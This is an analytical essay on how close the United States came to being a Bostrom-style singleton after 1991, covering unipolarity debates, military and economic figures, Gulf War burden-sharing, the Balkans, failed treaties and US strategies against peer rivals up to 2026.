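# American predominance after 1991: how close it came to a singleton and why it eroded

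## What a singleton is and what the unipolar moment was

The United States became the world's only superpower when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. It had by far the strongest armed forces and the largest economy, and most other rich countries were its allies. Political scientists call a world with one such state unipolar, and this was the first since the modern system of states took shape in Europe in the seventeenth century. American governments meant to keep their lead, but they never turned it into lasting control of world affairs, and by the 2020s China had become a rival with an economy of comparable size.

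The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes what full control would be, which makes it possible to say how far the United States fell short of it.

### Bostrom's definition

In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom borrowed the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He wrote that this agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

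The first power is demanding because of the word "any". A state that can defeat every current rival still lacks this power if it could not stop a new one from emerging over the next thirty years. The second power is closer to ordinary government. It means deciding who pays taxes, to whom, and where the borders run.

Under Bostrom's definition, the agency can take many forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. It could even be a shared moral code with no central office, if people everywhere adopted the code, favoured others who kept it and policed those who did not, and if it was detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. A singleton can also contain a great variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. An American singleton could therefore have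 existed alongside nearly two hundred countries with their own flags and elections, as long as those countries could not defy Washington on important matters and get away with it.

According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, for example, two states may both prefer that neither build an expensive and dangerous weapon, yet each builds it because it cannot be sure the other will hold back. An agency above them both could forbid the weapon and check that they obeyed.

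Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and he did not assume that it would be a good one. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, others overtake it, some of its people leave, and ideas and technology filter in from better-run places. Under a bad singleton there would be no better-run places. One might add that the same overtaking and spread of technology that rescue backward states also erode the lead of whichever state is in front.

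### Poles, hegemony and empire

International relations scholars have their own terms for dominance, most of them older than Bostrom's, and call great powers "poles". *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) uses the conventional definition of a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states use to achieve their goals, and that excels in all of them: population and territory, raw materials, economic capacity, military might and competent institutions. A country with a huge economy and a small army is therefore not a pole. The test is also relative, so a state qualifies by standing clearly apart from other states rather than by reaching a fixed number of soldiers or dollars. According to the paper, scholars largely agree that the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950, and one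 by the 1990s.

This measures the resources states have, which does not determine what they can get others to do. Ikenberry and colleagues deliberately use "unipolarity" only for the distribution of resources, whereas empire and hegemony are political relationships.

*What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate* (Nexon and Wright 2007) describes empire as rule through intermediaries, with the core striking a separate bargain with each periphery. Britain governed parts of India through princes who had their own treaties with the Crown. An imperial core stays dominant by keeping its peripheries divided. In a unipolar world, the other states are legally equal to the strongest one, and only fear and the burden of opposing it keep them from allying against it.

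Hegemony is a looser term. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), defines it strictly as the ability to control the external behaviour of all other states, and concludes that the United States was not a hegemon. Christopher Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), says that it was. He defines a hegemon as the only great power, with overwhelming military and economic strength that it deliberately uses to impose order in its own interest. But he accepts the theorist Robert Gilpin's observation that no state has ever completely controlled an international system, so he treats hegemony as a matter of degree. By his definition, a hegemon could fail to suppress an insurgency in Iraq, or to make North Korea and Iran halt their nuclear programmes, and still be a hegemon because it "gets most of what it wants an awful lot of the time". The two scholars differ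 here mainly over the definition, since neither believed that Washington could give orders to every other state.

The same literature often uses the term "primacy", which can mean either being the strongest state by a wide margin or the policy of staying so. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Layne finds both in the American record after 1991: a material lead that no other state matched, and efforts by successive presidents to keep it.

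World government is the most legally demanding of these ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes it as all humankind united under one political authority. The legal scholar Richard Falk, whom the entry quotes, said it requires at least compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes, general disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. The United Nations has never had anything like these powers over its members. Bostrom regards a world government as one of many kinds of singleton.

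A unipolar system is, by definition, not a singleton. Monteiro defines it as a system of many independent states, only one of which is a great power. The system is "anarchical", meaning that no authority exists above the states. It remains so because the strongest state's preponderance is incomplete. Other states keep real freedom of action, especially on issues they care about more than the strongest state does.

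Monteiro also distinguished minor powers, which cannot deter the United States, from major powers, which can. A major power has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, whoever attacks it. His examples were the eight other states with nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Although some of these were American allies and one was desperately poor, a state that eight governments could hope to hold off lacks the power over its surroundings that Bostrom described. If the strongest state came to control everyone's external behaviour, Monteiro would call the result a hierarchy, not a unipolar system. Such a state would be most of the way to a singleton, but it would still need control over matters such as taxation, and the means to keep its position.

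Counting poles can hide changes in American predominance after 1991, because the count changes only when a state crosses the threshold for being a pole. The American lead can shrink a great deal while the world remains unipolar by this measure. Brooks and Wohlforth believe that the United States will long remain the only superpower, but they came to reject unipolarity as a tool for assessing how its position has changed.

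### How the Cold War ended

The United States was already the richer and stronger of the two poles in the 1980s, and it became the only one because the Soviet Union collapsed.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, loosened Moscow's hold on Eastern Europe. The Berlin Wall came down in November 1989 and communist rule collapsed across the region. Gorbachev then agreed to German reunification and acquiesced when the new Germany joined NATO, the American-led military alliance. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union*, a short account by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, calls American policy in this period reactive. President George H. W. Bush let events unfold and tried not to make Gorbachev's position worse.

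The Soviet Union itself broke up in the second half of 1991. Gorbachev had planned a new treaty giving the Soviet republics more autonomy, to be signed on 20 August. Hard-line communists attempted a coup just before that date and held him for three days. The coup failed, but it ruined Gorbachev's authority and made a hero of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian leader who had defied it. On 1 December Ukrainians voted for independence. A week later Yeltsin and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus met at a hunting lodge in Belarus and signed an agreement to dissolve the Union. Yeltsin told Bush about the agreement before Gorbachev learned of it. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

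The National Security Archive (2021), a research organisation that obtains and publishes declassified records, concluded that keeping the Soviet Union together and backing Gorbachev remained at the core of American policy through 1991. Officials feared what one of them called "Yugoslavia with nuclear weapons", and more than 3,000 strategic nuclear weapons were stationed outside Russia, in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The defense secretary, Dick Cheney, dissented at a meeting on 5 September, arguing that a voluntary breakup was in the American interest, and the secretary of state, James Baker, reminded him of the bloodshed in Yugoslavia. The Office of the Historian describes a more hedged policy, in which Washington increased its contacts with Yeltsin while still supporting Gorbachev. Neither account shows the United States planning the breakup or bringing it about.

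The United States gained its lead through the Soviet Union's collapse, which gave it less control over its former rival than conquest would have. After winning the war in 1945, the Allies occupied Germany and Japan and rewrote their institutions. In 1991 there was no American occupation, and Soviet territory passed to new sovereign governments, including Russia's, which inherited a vast nuclear arsenal. Secretary of State James Baker set out five principles for the emerging republics, including democracy, respect for existing borders and minority rights. Republics that followed them could expect American cooperation, but they were free to refuse.

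### Krauthammer's "unipolar moment"

The newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer named the new situation in *The Unipolar Moment* (1990), more than a year before the Soviet Union ended. He had first made the argument in a lecture in September 1990, a few weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and he refers to the Gulf crisis throughout the essay.

Most commentators then expected the two-power world to give way to a multipolar one, with Japan and Germany (or a united Europe) as the new great powers. Krauthammer thought the Gulf crisis had already disproved this. Germany and Japan were rich but had "hidden under the table" since the shooting started. Only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to be decisive in any conflict it chose to enter. He dismissed the coalition against Iraq as "pseudo-multilateralism", in which one dominant power acted essentially alone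 and collected a ship here and a brigade there for appearances.

He also predicted that isolationism would revive in the United States and that the danger of war would grow. He thought war more likely because small, hostile and heavily armed countries, which he called "Weapon States", could now buy or build missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Iraq was his prototype, and North Korea was a candidate. He argued that someone had to deny such countries technology and, if necessary, disarm them by force, and he saw no one but the United States to do it. "The alternative to unipolarity is chaos," he wrote. In his last paragraph he urged Americans to lead by "unashamedly laying down the rules of world order" and enforcing them. This is the closest the essay comes to describing something like a singleton, though he was proposing a policy and expected allies to follow the American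 lead.

Krauthammer expected multipolarity to come in time. In "perhaps another generation or so", he wrote, there would be great powers equal to the United States, and the world would resemble the one before 1914. If Americans ran their economy into the ground, the unipolar moment might last one decade, "rather than, say, three or four". Monteiro later cited the essay's title phrase as an example of the 1990s belief that unipolarity would not last. The phrase fits that belief, but the citation is a little unfair to the essay, because Krauthammer expected the "moment" to last for decades.

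Krauthammer thought American predominance was threatened more by problems at home than by commitments abroad. The historian Paul Kennedy had popularised the idea of "imperial overstretch", in which a great power ruins itself through such commitments. Krauthammer answered that defence took 5.4 percent of American output in 1990, against almost twice that under President Kennedy. If the economy failed, the causes would be domestic: low savings, poor schools, stagnant productivity, and a public that wanted higher living standards without paying for them. He was less sure that the public was willing to carry the burden of predominance than that the country was able to. But his essay also includes some evidence that casts doubt on the country's ability. American cabinet secretaries were "rattling tin cups" around the world to pay for the Gulf deployment, which a singleton could have funded by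 levying a tax.

Twelve years later, with the Taliban driven from power in Afghanistan and an invasion of Iraq in prospect, Krauthammer (2002) wrote in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* that his 1990 estimate that unipolarity would last thirty or forty years, which had seemed bold at the time, now seemed "rather modest". "The unipolar moment has become the unipolar era," he wrote. He argued that Japan had declined, Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and the other great powers had aligned with Washington, although history suggested that they would combine against it. Only China had gained, and it would need decades to mount a challenge even if its growth never slowed. He conceded that he had been wrong about isolationism, but his view of the main risk had hardly changed. Apart from rogue states with weapons of mass destruction, he saw the challenge to unipolarity as "not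 from the outside but from the inside", and thought the outcome would depend on whether Americans wished to keep their position.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington had already disputed the label in 1999, calling the system "uni-multipolar" because the one superpower could block what others wanted but needed their help to achieve its own ends. Krauthammer, drawing on an article by Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, replied that such critics were asking the United States to achieve all its goals everywhere by itself, a standard "not for unipolarity but for divinity". The reply works as a defence of the word "unipolar", but the standard he found absurd is fairly close to Bostrom's, which requires that the top agency be able to stop any threat to its supremacy. A state could therefore pass every test of unipolarity that Krauthammer set and still fall far short of being a singleton.

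Bostrom described how a decisive lead could become a singleton. An agency that gained such a lead through a technological breakthrough could use it to keep others from catching up, above all in the technologies its security depended on. The United States gained its lead differently, and for some years after 1991 no state could take it away. Krauthammer argued that the United States went no further because Americans did not want to. In his view, their country "did not come to rule" and was always looking for the exit. That may be so, but Washington did want to prevent new rivals, stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and have governments of its choosing in Baghdad and Kabul. Where it tried and failed, something besides a lack of desire must also have kept it from turning its lead into lasting control.

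## How close the United States came to a singleton after 1991

The American lead over other states was largest between about 1991 and 2003. "Singleton", like "unipolar", is a yes-or-no label that doesn't show how close a country came to qualifying, so considering each part of Bostrom's definition separately is more useful.

### The lead in figures

At market exchange rates, the United States produced 29.5 percent of the world's output in 1999, against 14 percent for Japan and 3.4 percent for China, as Posen reported in *Command of the Commons* (2003). Adjusted for domestic prices, the shares were 23 percent for the United States, 10 percent for China and 7 percent for Japan. By either measure, the American economy was more than twice the size of the next largest. Its share of world output had also risen during the 1990s, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited in The National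 Interest's *Empire Falls*.

The military gap was wider. *Military expenditure*, a chapter by Sköns, Omitoogun and colleagues in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put the US share of world military spending at 43 percent in 2002. In 2004, with wars under way in Afghanistan and Iraq, the share was 47 percent, according to SIPRI's *Military expenditure*. These figures also use market exchange rates, which understate how many soldiers and locally made weapons a poorer country's money buys. Measured by domestic purchasing power, the United States still ranked first, but it was followed by China, India and Russia, ahead of Japan and the European countries.

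The United States spent 3.5 percent of its output on its military. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, calculated that it spent three times as much on military research and development as the next six powers combined. They thought the real novelty was that one state led in every kind of power at once. Britain had the leading navy and commerce of the nineteenth century, but France and Russia outspent it on arms, and by the early 1870s the American economy was as large as Britain's. Paul Kennedy, who had popularised the idea of imperial overstretch, had changed his mind by 2002. He wrote, "Nothing has ever existed like this disparity of power," in a passage that Krauthammer quoted.

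Most of the other large military powers were American allies. Of the five biggest spenders in 2002 (the United States, Japan, Britain, France and China), only China was outside the American alliance system. The Pentagon cut its troops stationed on land abroad from 480,000 in 1988 to 210,000 in 1997, but it kept most of its Cold War bases and had installations in about three dozen foreign countries and territories. After the attacks of September 2001, it also negotiated the use of former Soviet air bases in Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

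### Command of the commons

Posen argued that the United States had "command of the commons", by which he meant the sea, space, and the air above about 15,000 feet. This was a claim about what American forces could do, which totals of money and troops do not show. No state owns the sea or space, and although airspace legally belongs to the country beneath it, few countries could keep American warplanes out of theirs above that height.

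Other states could still use the commons in peacetime. Command meant that the United States got vastly more military use out of them than anyone else, could credibly threaten to shut others out, and would defeat any state that fought it for control. The defeated state could not try again for a very long time.

The equipment was expensive enough to deter imitators. In 2003 the US Navy had 54 nuclear-powered attack submarines and 12 aircraft carriers, nine of them nuclear-powered. France had the only other nuclear-powered carrier. American military and commercial satellites made up nearly half of all working satellites. The Pentagon also ran GPS, the satellite navigation system that much of the world relied on, and could electronically restrict other users' access to it. American aircraft could find and destroy targets deep inside a continent, whereas nineteenth-century Britain, which had also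 commanded the sea, could strike quickly only within range of its ships' guns.

In the commons, the United States came close to having the first power in Bostrom's definition of a singleton, the ability to prevent threats to its own supremacy. Posen expected that if an enemy attacked American satellites, the United States would rebuild them after a difficult period, insist that the defeated enemy give up anti-satellite weapons permanently, and probably claim a special role in policing space.

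But people live on land, not in the commons, and land is where states collect taxes and enforce borders. There American forces entered what Posen called the "contested zone", which also included the air below 15,000 feet and the waters within several hundred kilometres of a hostile shore. In this zone the local side usually cared more about the outcome, had more young men to send, and knew the ground. Its weapons were cheap. In one raid during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi observer saw American attack helicopters take off and reported them by mobile phone, and the defenders switched off the local power grid for a few seconds to alert the remaining gunners. Anti-aircraft guns damaged 27 of the 35 helicopters, and the Americans lost one more.

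Posen expected the United States to keep winning wars in this zone, but with losses. He concluded that it could maintain its alliances and bases in the main regions of the world, but probably could not sustain primacy, meaning a policy of consolidating and extending its lead by its own strength.

### Preventing challengers

No state or alliance tried to match American military power in these years, and after 1995 most major powers were cutting their military spending relative to the size of their economies. Brooks and Wohlforth gave several reasons why no one mounted a challenge. The United States is an ocean away from the other powers, which makes it less threatening than a strong neighbour. China, Russia, Japan and Germany are all close to countries that would be alarmed if they armed. An alliance against Washington would have to coordinate several governments, while the United States could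 act through one. The potential challengers were also either populous or rich, while the United States was both.

These are good reasons for expecting a long lead, but most of them, including the oceans and China's poverty, owed little to American policy. Brooks and Wohlforth thought that China and India would need at least a generation to become rich, and they cited a projection by China's own intelligence agency that China would have between a third and a half of American capabilities in 2020. *American Ascendancy*, a 1999 essay in The National Interest by the Australian scholar Coral Bell, put a Chinese military challenge about forty-five years away. Posen wrote that if another country did come to rival the United States in wealth and technology, a challenge would be hard to prevent. All of them expected the lead to last for some time, but Bostrom's definition requires the ability to stop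 a challenger, which is different from expecting that none will appear soon.

Other governments were already reducing American predominance in limited ways. The European Union decided to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because its advocates feared that Europe would otherwise lose its "autonomy in defense". China bought long-range Russian anti-aircraft missiles, which Posen regarded as the most serious threat to American command of the air. Russia kept a nuclear arsenal that could destroy the United States.

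### Taxing other countries

The 1991 Gulf War is the best evidence that the United States could make other countries pay for its actions. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United States sent 540,000 personnel, and another 36 countries contributed forces or support units. By the end of February 1991, the coalition had driven the Iraqis out.

The Gulf War cost the United States about $61 billion beyond the normal cost of its forces. US allies pledged about $54 billion, according to Conahan's testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, in *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (1991). GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992) records receipts of $53.7 billion by the following April. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, the two countries the war most directly protected, pledged about three-fifths of the money, $16.8 billion and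 $16.0 billion respectively. Japan pledged $10.1 billion, Germany $6.6 billion and the United Arab Emirates $4.1 billion.

Japan's contribution to the Gulf War was unlike a tax, because Japan decided how much to pay and where the money went. In January 1991 it promised $9 billion in cash, and American officials believed that all of it was for the United States. A few weeks later Japan announced that the money was for the whole multinational force and that the Diet, its parliament, would have to approve it. By the time the Diet did, the yen had fallen, which reduced the dollar value of the promise. Some of the money went to other countries. Conahan knew of no signed agreement that Washington could appeal to, and in July President Bush accepted the Japanese position. South Korea won a similar but smaller dispute.

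Iraq had no such choice, because the Security Council required it to compensate the victims of its invasion of Kuwait out of its oil exports, at first with 30 percent of the proceeds. The rate fell over time to 3 percent, and the last payment, in January 2022, brought the total to $52.4 billion, according to UN News' *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion* (2022). This levy on a sovereign state, collected for three decades, was the nearest thing to a world tax in the whole period. But it fell on one defeated country, the money went to claimants and not to the US Treasury, and the Soviet Union or China could have vetoed it.

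Some critics see the dollar as a subtler kind of tax. Foreign central banks and investors want dollars because everyone else uses them, so they lend to the United States on easy terms. In the 1960s the French finance minister Valéry Giscard d'Estaing called this an "exorbitant privilege". According to Fried (2023), in *The U.S. Dollar as an International Currency and Its Economic Effects*, a Congressional Budget Office working paper, foreign demand does lower American interest rates. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, thought the benefit small. In Brookings' *The dollar's international role* he estimated that banknotes held abroad save the United States about $20 billion a year in interest, and he pointed out that the American government generally pays no less to borrow than other creditworthy governments do. Both can be right, because American rates can be lower than they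 would be without the dollar's special role and still be no lower than Germany's.

Whatever its size, the privilege depends on people choosing to hold dollars. Fried finds that it becomes a cost in a crisis, when wealth flows from the United States to the rest of the world. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Exorbitant Privilege Gained and Lost*, found that investors let first the Dutch Republic, then Britain and then the United States borrow more than their future budget surpluses could justify. The Dutch and the British lost this advantage when their public finances worsened. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Dollar Erosion*, see signs that the American advantage has been shrinking since about 2023.

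### Drawing borders

The United States had more success with territory. It led a coalition that reversed Iraq's annexation of Kuwait, and a UN commission then marked out the border between the two countries. But the coalition went no further than restoring the old border, and it left Saddam Hussein in power.

In Bosnia, the United States helped draw a new internal boundary. Bosnia had been a republic of Yugoslavia, and as Yugoslavia broke up, war began in 1992 among Bosnia's Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims). For three years the United States left the problem largely to the Europeans and the United Nations. In the late summer of 1995, NATO aircraft bombed the Bosnian Serb army while Croatian and Bosniak troops advanced against it. That November, American negotiators brought the presidents of Serbia, Croatia and Bosnia to an air force base at Dayton, Ohio, where they reached an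 agreement after three weeks. Bosnia remained a single state, but a Bosniak-Croat federation received 51 percent of the land and a Serb republic 49 percent. American diplomats had pressed three governments into accepting this division, but it roughly matched what the armies already held, and it left the Bosnian Serbs with their own republic even though they had been the main target of NATO's bombs.

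Kosovo was a province of Serbia with an ethnic Albanian majority. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro) for 78 days, without the Security Council's authorisation, until its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdrew his forces from the province. American aircraft flew more than 70 percent of the missions, and Bell notes that nearly all missions depended on American surveillance and targeting. The United States had forced a government to give up control of a province, over Russian objections. But it could not give the province to anyone else, and the Security Council resolution that put Kosovo under UN administration also reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty over it.

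Nine years later Kosovo declared independence, and the United States recognised it the next day. Russia, China and India refused to, and so did Spain, a NATO ally with separatists of its own. The prospect of a Russian veto has kept Kosovo out of the United Nations. The United States was powerful enough to detach a territory of fewer than two million people, but it could not settle who had sovereignty over it. All three cases involved small or isolated opponents. Nobody in Washington proposed to change the borders in Chechnya, Tibet or Kashmir. Bell, who generally thought that American predominance would discourage war, conceded that India and Pakistan were "too big to bully".

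### Solving coordination problems

By the late 1990s the United States was often the obstacle to global agreements. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty addressed a clear case of the arms race problem that Bostrom thought a singleton could solve. President Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, ratify it.

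The United States also stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries from limits on their emissions. The protocol, which governments concluded that December, exempted them. Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

The International Criminal Court was a different sort of failure, because other countries went ahead despite American opposition. In 1998, 120 governments voted in Rome to create a permanent court for war crimes and crimes against humanity, and the United States was one of seven that voted against it. The court was established in 2002 with jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the nationality of the accused. A country with effective control of world affairs would hardly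 have let others set up a court that claimed authority over its soldiers.

The United States arguably did not want Kyoto or the court, so its staying out does not show that it was unable to solve the problems they addressed. This explanation is less convincing for the test ban, which the president wanted but could not get the Senate to approve. Even with the Senate's approval, the treaty would have needed India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had not signed.

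### One agency or a coalition

The Senate's vote raises the question of whether the United States was a single agency. Presidents and Congress disagreed, and elections replaced the people in charge every few years. In *The Lonely Superpower* (1999), Huntington doubted that the public would support any attempt to run the world. He cited a 1997 poll in which 13 percent of Americans wanted a preeminent role for their country and 74 percent wanted it to share power with others.

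This objection is weak under Bostrom's definition. Bostrom allows a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives to decide its goals, and a legislature overruling a president is one way for an agency to reach a decision. The United States had one army, one treasury and an agreed procedure for settling disputes, which made it about as unified as any large democracy. That procedure made long-term plans harder to keep, but this matters more to whether the country could stay supreme than to whether it counted as a single agency.

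Perhaps the near-singleton was the whole American-led coalition. Bell argued that the Clinton administration was running a unipolar world "as if it were a concert of powers", like the one that managed Europe after 1815. The administration sought approval for its plans from the Security Council, NATO and other bodies, partly because allied governments could then defend their support more easily at home. She thought that if Russia could be drawn in as well, any effective challenge would be far in the future.

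According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, the American share of world military spending hovered around 40 percent from 1993 to 2017, but the second-rank powers could have mounted a credible challenge if they had combined. On this view, the United States had no military equal because so many capable states accepted its leadership and chose not to arm against it. That seems right, at least for Germany and Japan, which had the money and technology to build much larger militaries.

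The coalition had more of the world's power than the United States alone, but it was much less of a single decision-maker. When American and British aircraft struck Iraq in December 1998, no Arab government endorsed the attack, not even Kuwait's, and Saudi Arabia refused to let American fighters based there take part. In 2003 Turkey, a NATO member, would not let American troops invade Iraq from its territory. The invasion went ahead from the Gulf, but Turkey had shown that a member could refuse the United States on a matter of war. The allies had no common legislature or treasury, and no procedure for binding a government that disagreed.

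### Huntington's objection

Huntington denied that the world was even unipolar. He reserved that word for a system with one superpower, no significant major powers and many minor ones, in which the superpower could settle important issues alone and no combination of other states could prevent it. He thought Rome had come close for several centuries, and China at times in East Asia. He called the world after the Cold War "uni-multipolar", meaning that the superpower needed the help of other major powers to settle important issues but could block them from acting without it. The treaties of these years mostly fit that description, though the United States failed to prevent the creation of the International Criminal Court.

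Huntington also wrote that a serious American military intervention required the approval of some international organisation, the participation of allies, no American casualties and almost no civilian ones. The Kosovo war, which began just as his essay appeared, nearly met these conditions. NATO approved it, allies took part and no American died in combat, though the bombing killed several hundred civilians. But Huntington underestimated the willingness of the United States to start a war that did not meet them. Four years later it invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval and against the wishes of France and Germany, and accepted casualties.

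Brooks and Wohlforth, whose reply Krauthammer borrowed, pointed out that nobody had held earlier great powers to such a standard. Huntington nevertheless described the 1990s well. He was weaker on the future, forecasting that a "truly multipolar" world would replace the arrangement in one or two decades. In an early reply, Nossal (1999) accepted the description as "not unreasonable" but argued that the United States could not become an ordinary major power any time soon. When Brooks and Wohlforth revisited the subject seventeen years later, they found China well ahead of the other major powers but still far below the American level.

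The table shows how fully the United States of 1991 to 2003 met each part of Bostrom's definition. The entry on territory also covers Kosovo's declaration of independence in 2008.

| Criterion | Grade | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Be a single agency | Met | The Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, and the president could not ratify it without the Senate |
| Stand above every other agency | Unmet | Turkey refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory in 2003 |
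| Prevent threats to its existence | Unmet | Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal in 1991 |
| Keep existing states from challenging its supremacy | Met | No rival coalition formed, even after the Kosovo war of 1999 |
| Keep new challengers from arising | Unmet | China's economy kept growing fast throughout the period |
| Control taxation | Unmet | Japan decided how to divide its Gulf War payment in 1991, and Bush accepted this |
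| Allocate territory | Partly met | NATO forced Yugoslav troops out of Kosovo in 1999, but Russia and others rejected its independence in 2008 |
| Solve global coordination problems | Unmet | The Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed it |

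## American strategies for preventing a rival of equal rank

The United States tried to keep new challengers from arising but never gained the power to do so. In early 1992, Pentagon planners made preventing such challengers their first objective, and presidents of both parties pursued some version of that goal for the next quarter century. Strategists call this kind of challenger a peer competitor, meaning a state able to face the United States as an equal in a major region or worldwide.

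### The leaked guidance of 1992

The Defense Planning Guidance is the classified document in which the Pentagon's civilian leaders tell the armed services what to plan and budget for. The first one after the Soviet collapse went out for comment in draft on 18 February 1992. Its drafters wrote that "our first objective is to prevent the reemergence of a new rival," by which they meant a threat on the scale of the former Soviet Union (reprinted in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals*, 1992). To stop one from forming, they wanted to keep any hostile power from dominating a region rich enough to support a bid for global power. The regions they listed were Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet territory and Southwest Asia, which includes the Persian Gulf.

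The drafters did not rely on force alone. Washington should take enough account of other industrial nations' interests that those nations would see no reason to challenge its leadership. It should also keep the means to deter possible competitors "from even aspiring to a larger global role". Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was delighted. "You've discovered a new rationale for our role in the world," he told Zalmay Khalilzad, whose office had written the draft, as Khalilzad recalls in The National Interest's *Was the Iraq War Conceived in a Secret 1992 Document?*

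According to the National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), an official who received the draft thought the public should debate it and passed it to The New York Times, which ran the story on its front page on 8 March. Senator Joseph Biden called it "literally a Pax Americana". Patrick Buchanan, who was challenging President Bush for the Republican nomination, saw it as a formula for endless intervention in other people's quarrels. The historian John Lewis Gaddis was "a little surprised somebody would put this kind of thing down on paper".

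Some readers thought the draft was aimed at friends as well as enemies, including Germany, Japan and India. The Pentagon's spokesman, Pete Williams, replied that the draft was concerned only with "a hostile superpower", according to Tyler (1992) in *Senior U.S. Officials Assail Lone-Superpower Policy*. Krauthammer defended the draft more bluntly, writing that the alternative was "Japanese carriers patrolling the Strait of Malacca, and a nuclear Germany dominating Europe", in a column that Militarist Monitor's *1992 Draft Defense Planning Guidance* quotes.

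Lewis Libby, a senior Pentagon official, oversaw the rewriting. "Rival" became "hostile power", "preeminent responsibility" became "leadership", and the language about allies became warmer. In May the Times reported that the Pentagon had dropped the goal of blocking new superpowers. But Paul Wolfowitz, the under secretary for policy, assured Cheney that the text was still "rather hard-hitting" and that it kept the substance Cheney had liked. Cheney published the document in January 1993, in the administration's last weeks, and the press paid little attention.

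The historian Hal Brands studied the declassified records and concluded in *Choosing Primacy* (2018) that the draft stated, in unusually sharp language, what nearly all of Bush's senior officials already believed. He notes that the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later called the draft "arrogant", yet the White House approved the revised version with only minor edits.

### From engagement to open rivalry

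Bill Clinton's deputy campaign manager had dismissed the guidance as "an excuse for big budgets", but Clinton followed much of it as president. In *A National Security Strategy of Engagement and Enlargement* (1995), his White House set out to stay active abroad and add to the world's market democracies. His Pentagon wanted forces that could win two regional wars at nearly the same time, partly as insurance against a future adversary stronger than expected.

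George W. Bush's administration came closest to repeating the 1992 language in public. *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002) promised forces strong enough to dissuade adversaries from a military build-up in hopes of "surpassing, or equaling, the power of the ...". Unlike deterrence, which discourages an attack, dissuasion is meant to discourage a country from entering the competition at all. The Pentagon had adopted the term in 2001, and Kugler, in *Dissuasion as a Strategic Concept*, complained that the administration had yet to explain how dissuasion would work. The strategy also welcomed a strong, peaceful and prosperous China, but warned Beijing that pursuing advanced weapons would only hold back China's own rise.

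The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq took up most of the following decade. In 2011 Barack Obama announced a turn to Asia. He sent Marines to train in northern Australia, and his Pentagon planned to have 60 percent of the navy's ships in the Pacific by 2020. His negotiators worked on a twelve-country Pacific trade agreement that excluded China. Obama's officials still said they welcomed China's rise. Donald Trump withdrew from the trade agreement in his first week in office.

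In his first National Security Strategy, in December 2017, Trump named China and Russia as rivals that were trying to erode American security and prosperity. He rejected the assumption that including rivals in international institutions and trade would turn them into trustworthy partners. A month later the Pentagon made long-term competition with the two countries its main priority, as CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* recounts. Joe Biden kept China as the top priority and in 2022 restricted exports of advanced chips to it.

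When Trump returned to office, his officials began to say that unipolarity was over. On 30 January 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the interviewer Megyn Kelly that a world with a single dominant power was "not normal" and had been "an anomaly" produced by the end of the Cold War. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published that December, rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination" and accused earlier elites of pursuing an impossible goal.

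The new strategy no longer aimed to prevent an equal from emerging, and it described the American and Chinese economies as "near-peers". The administration still wanted the world's strongest economy and military, and preeminence in the Western Hemisphere. It also promised to work with allies to keep any other nation from dominating the world or, in some cases, a region, which is close to the regional part of the 1992 objective.

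In *The Unipolar Delusion*, Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026) doubt that American behaviour has changed as much as the language. Their main example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Washington moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf and used up cruise missiles intended for the Pacific.

### Outspending rivals

Throughout these years Washington outspent possible rivals, reassured its allies, and drew other powers into its institutions and markets. Military spending, the most visible of these instruments, had fallen to about 3 percent of American output by the late 1990s, but the American share of the world total held up because most other countries had cut faster. In 1996, after China held missile tests near Taiwan, Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Defense Secretary William Perry said that "the premier military power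 in the Western Pacific is the United States".

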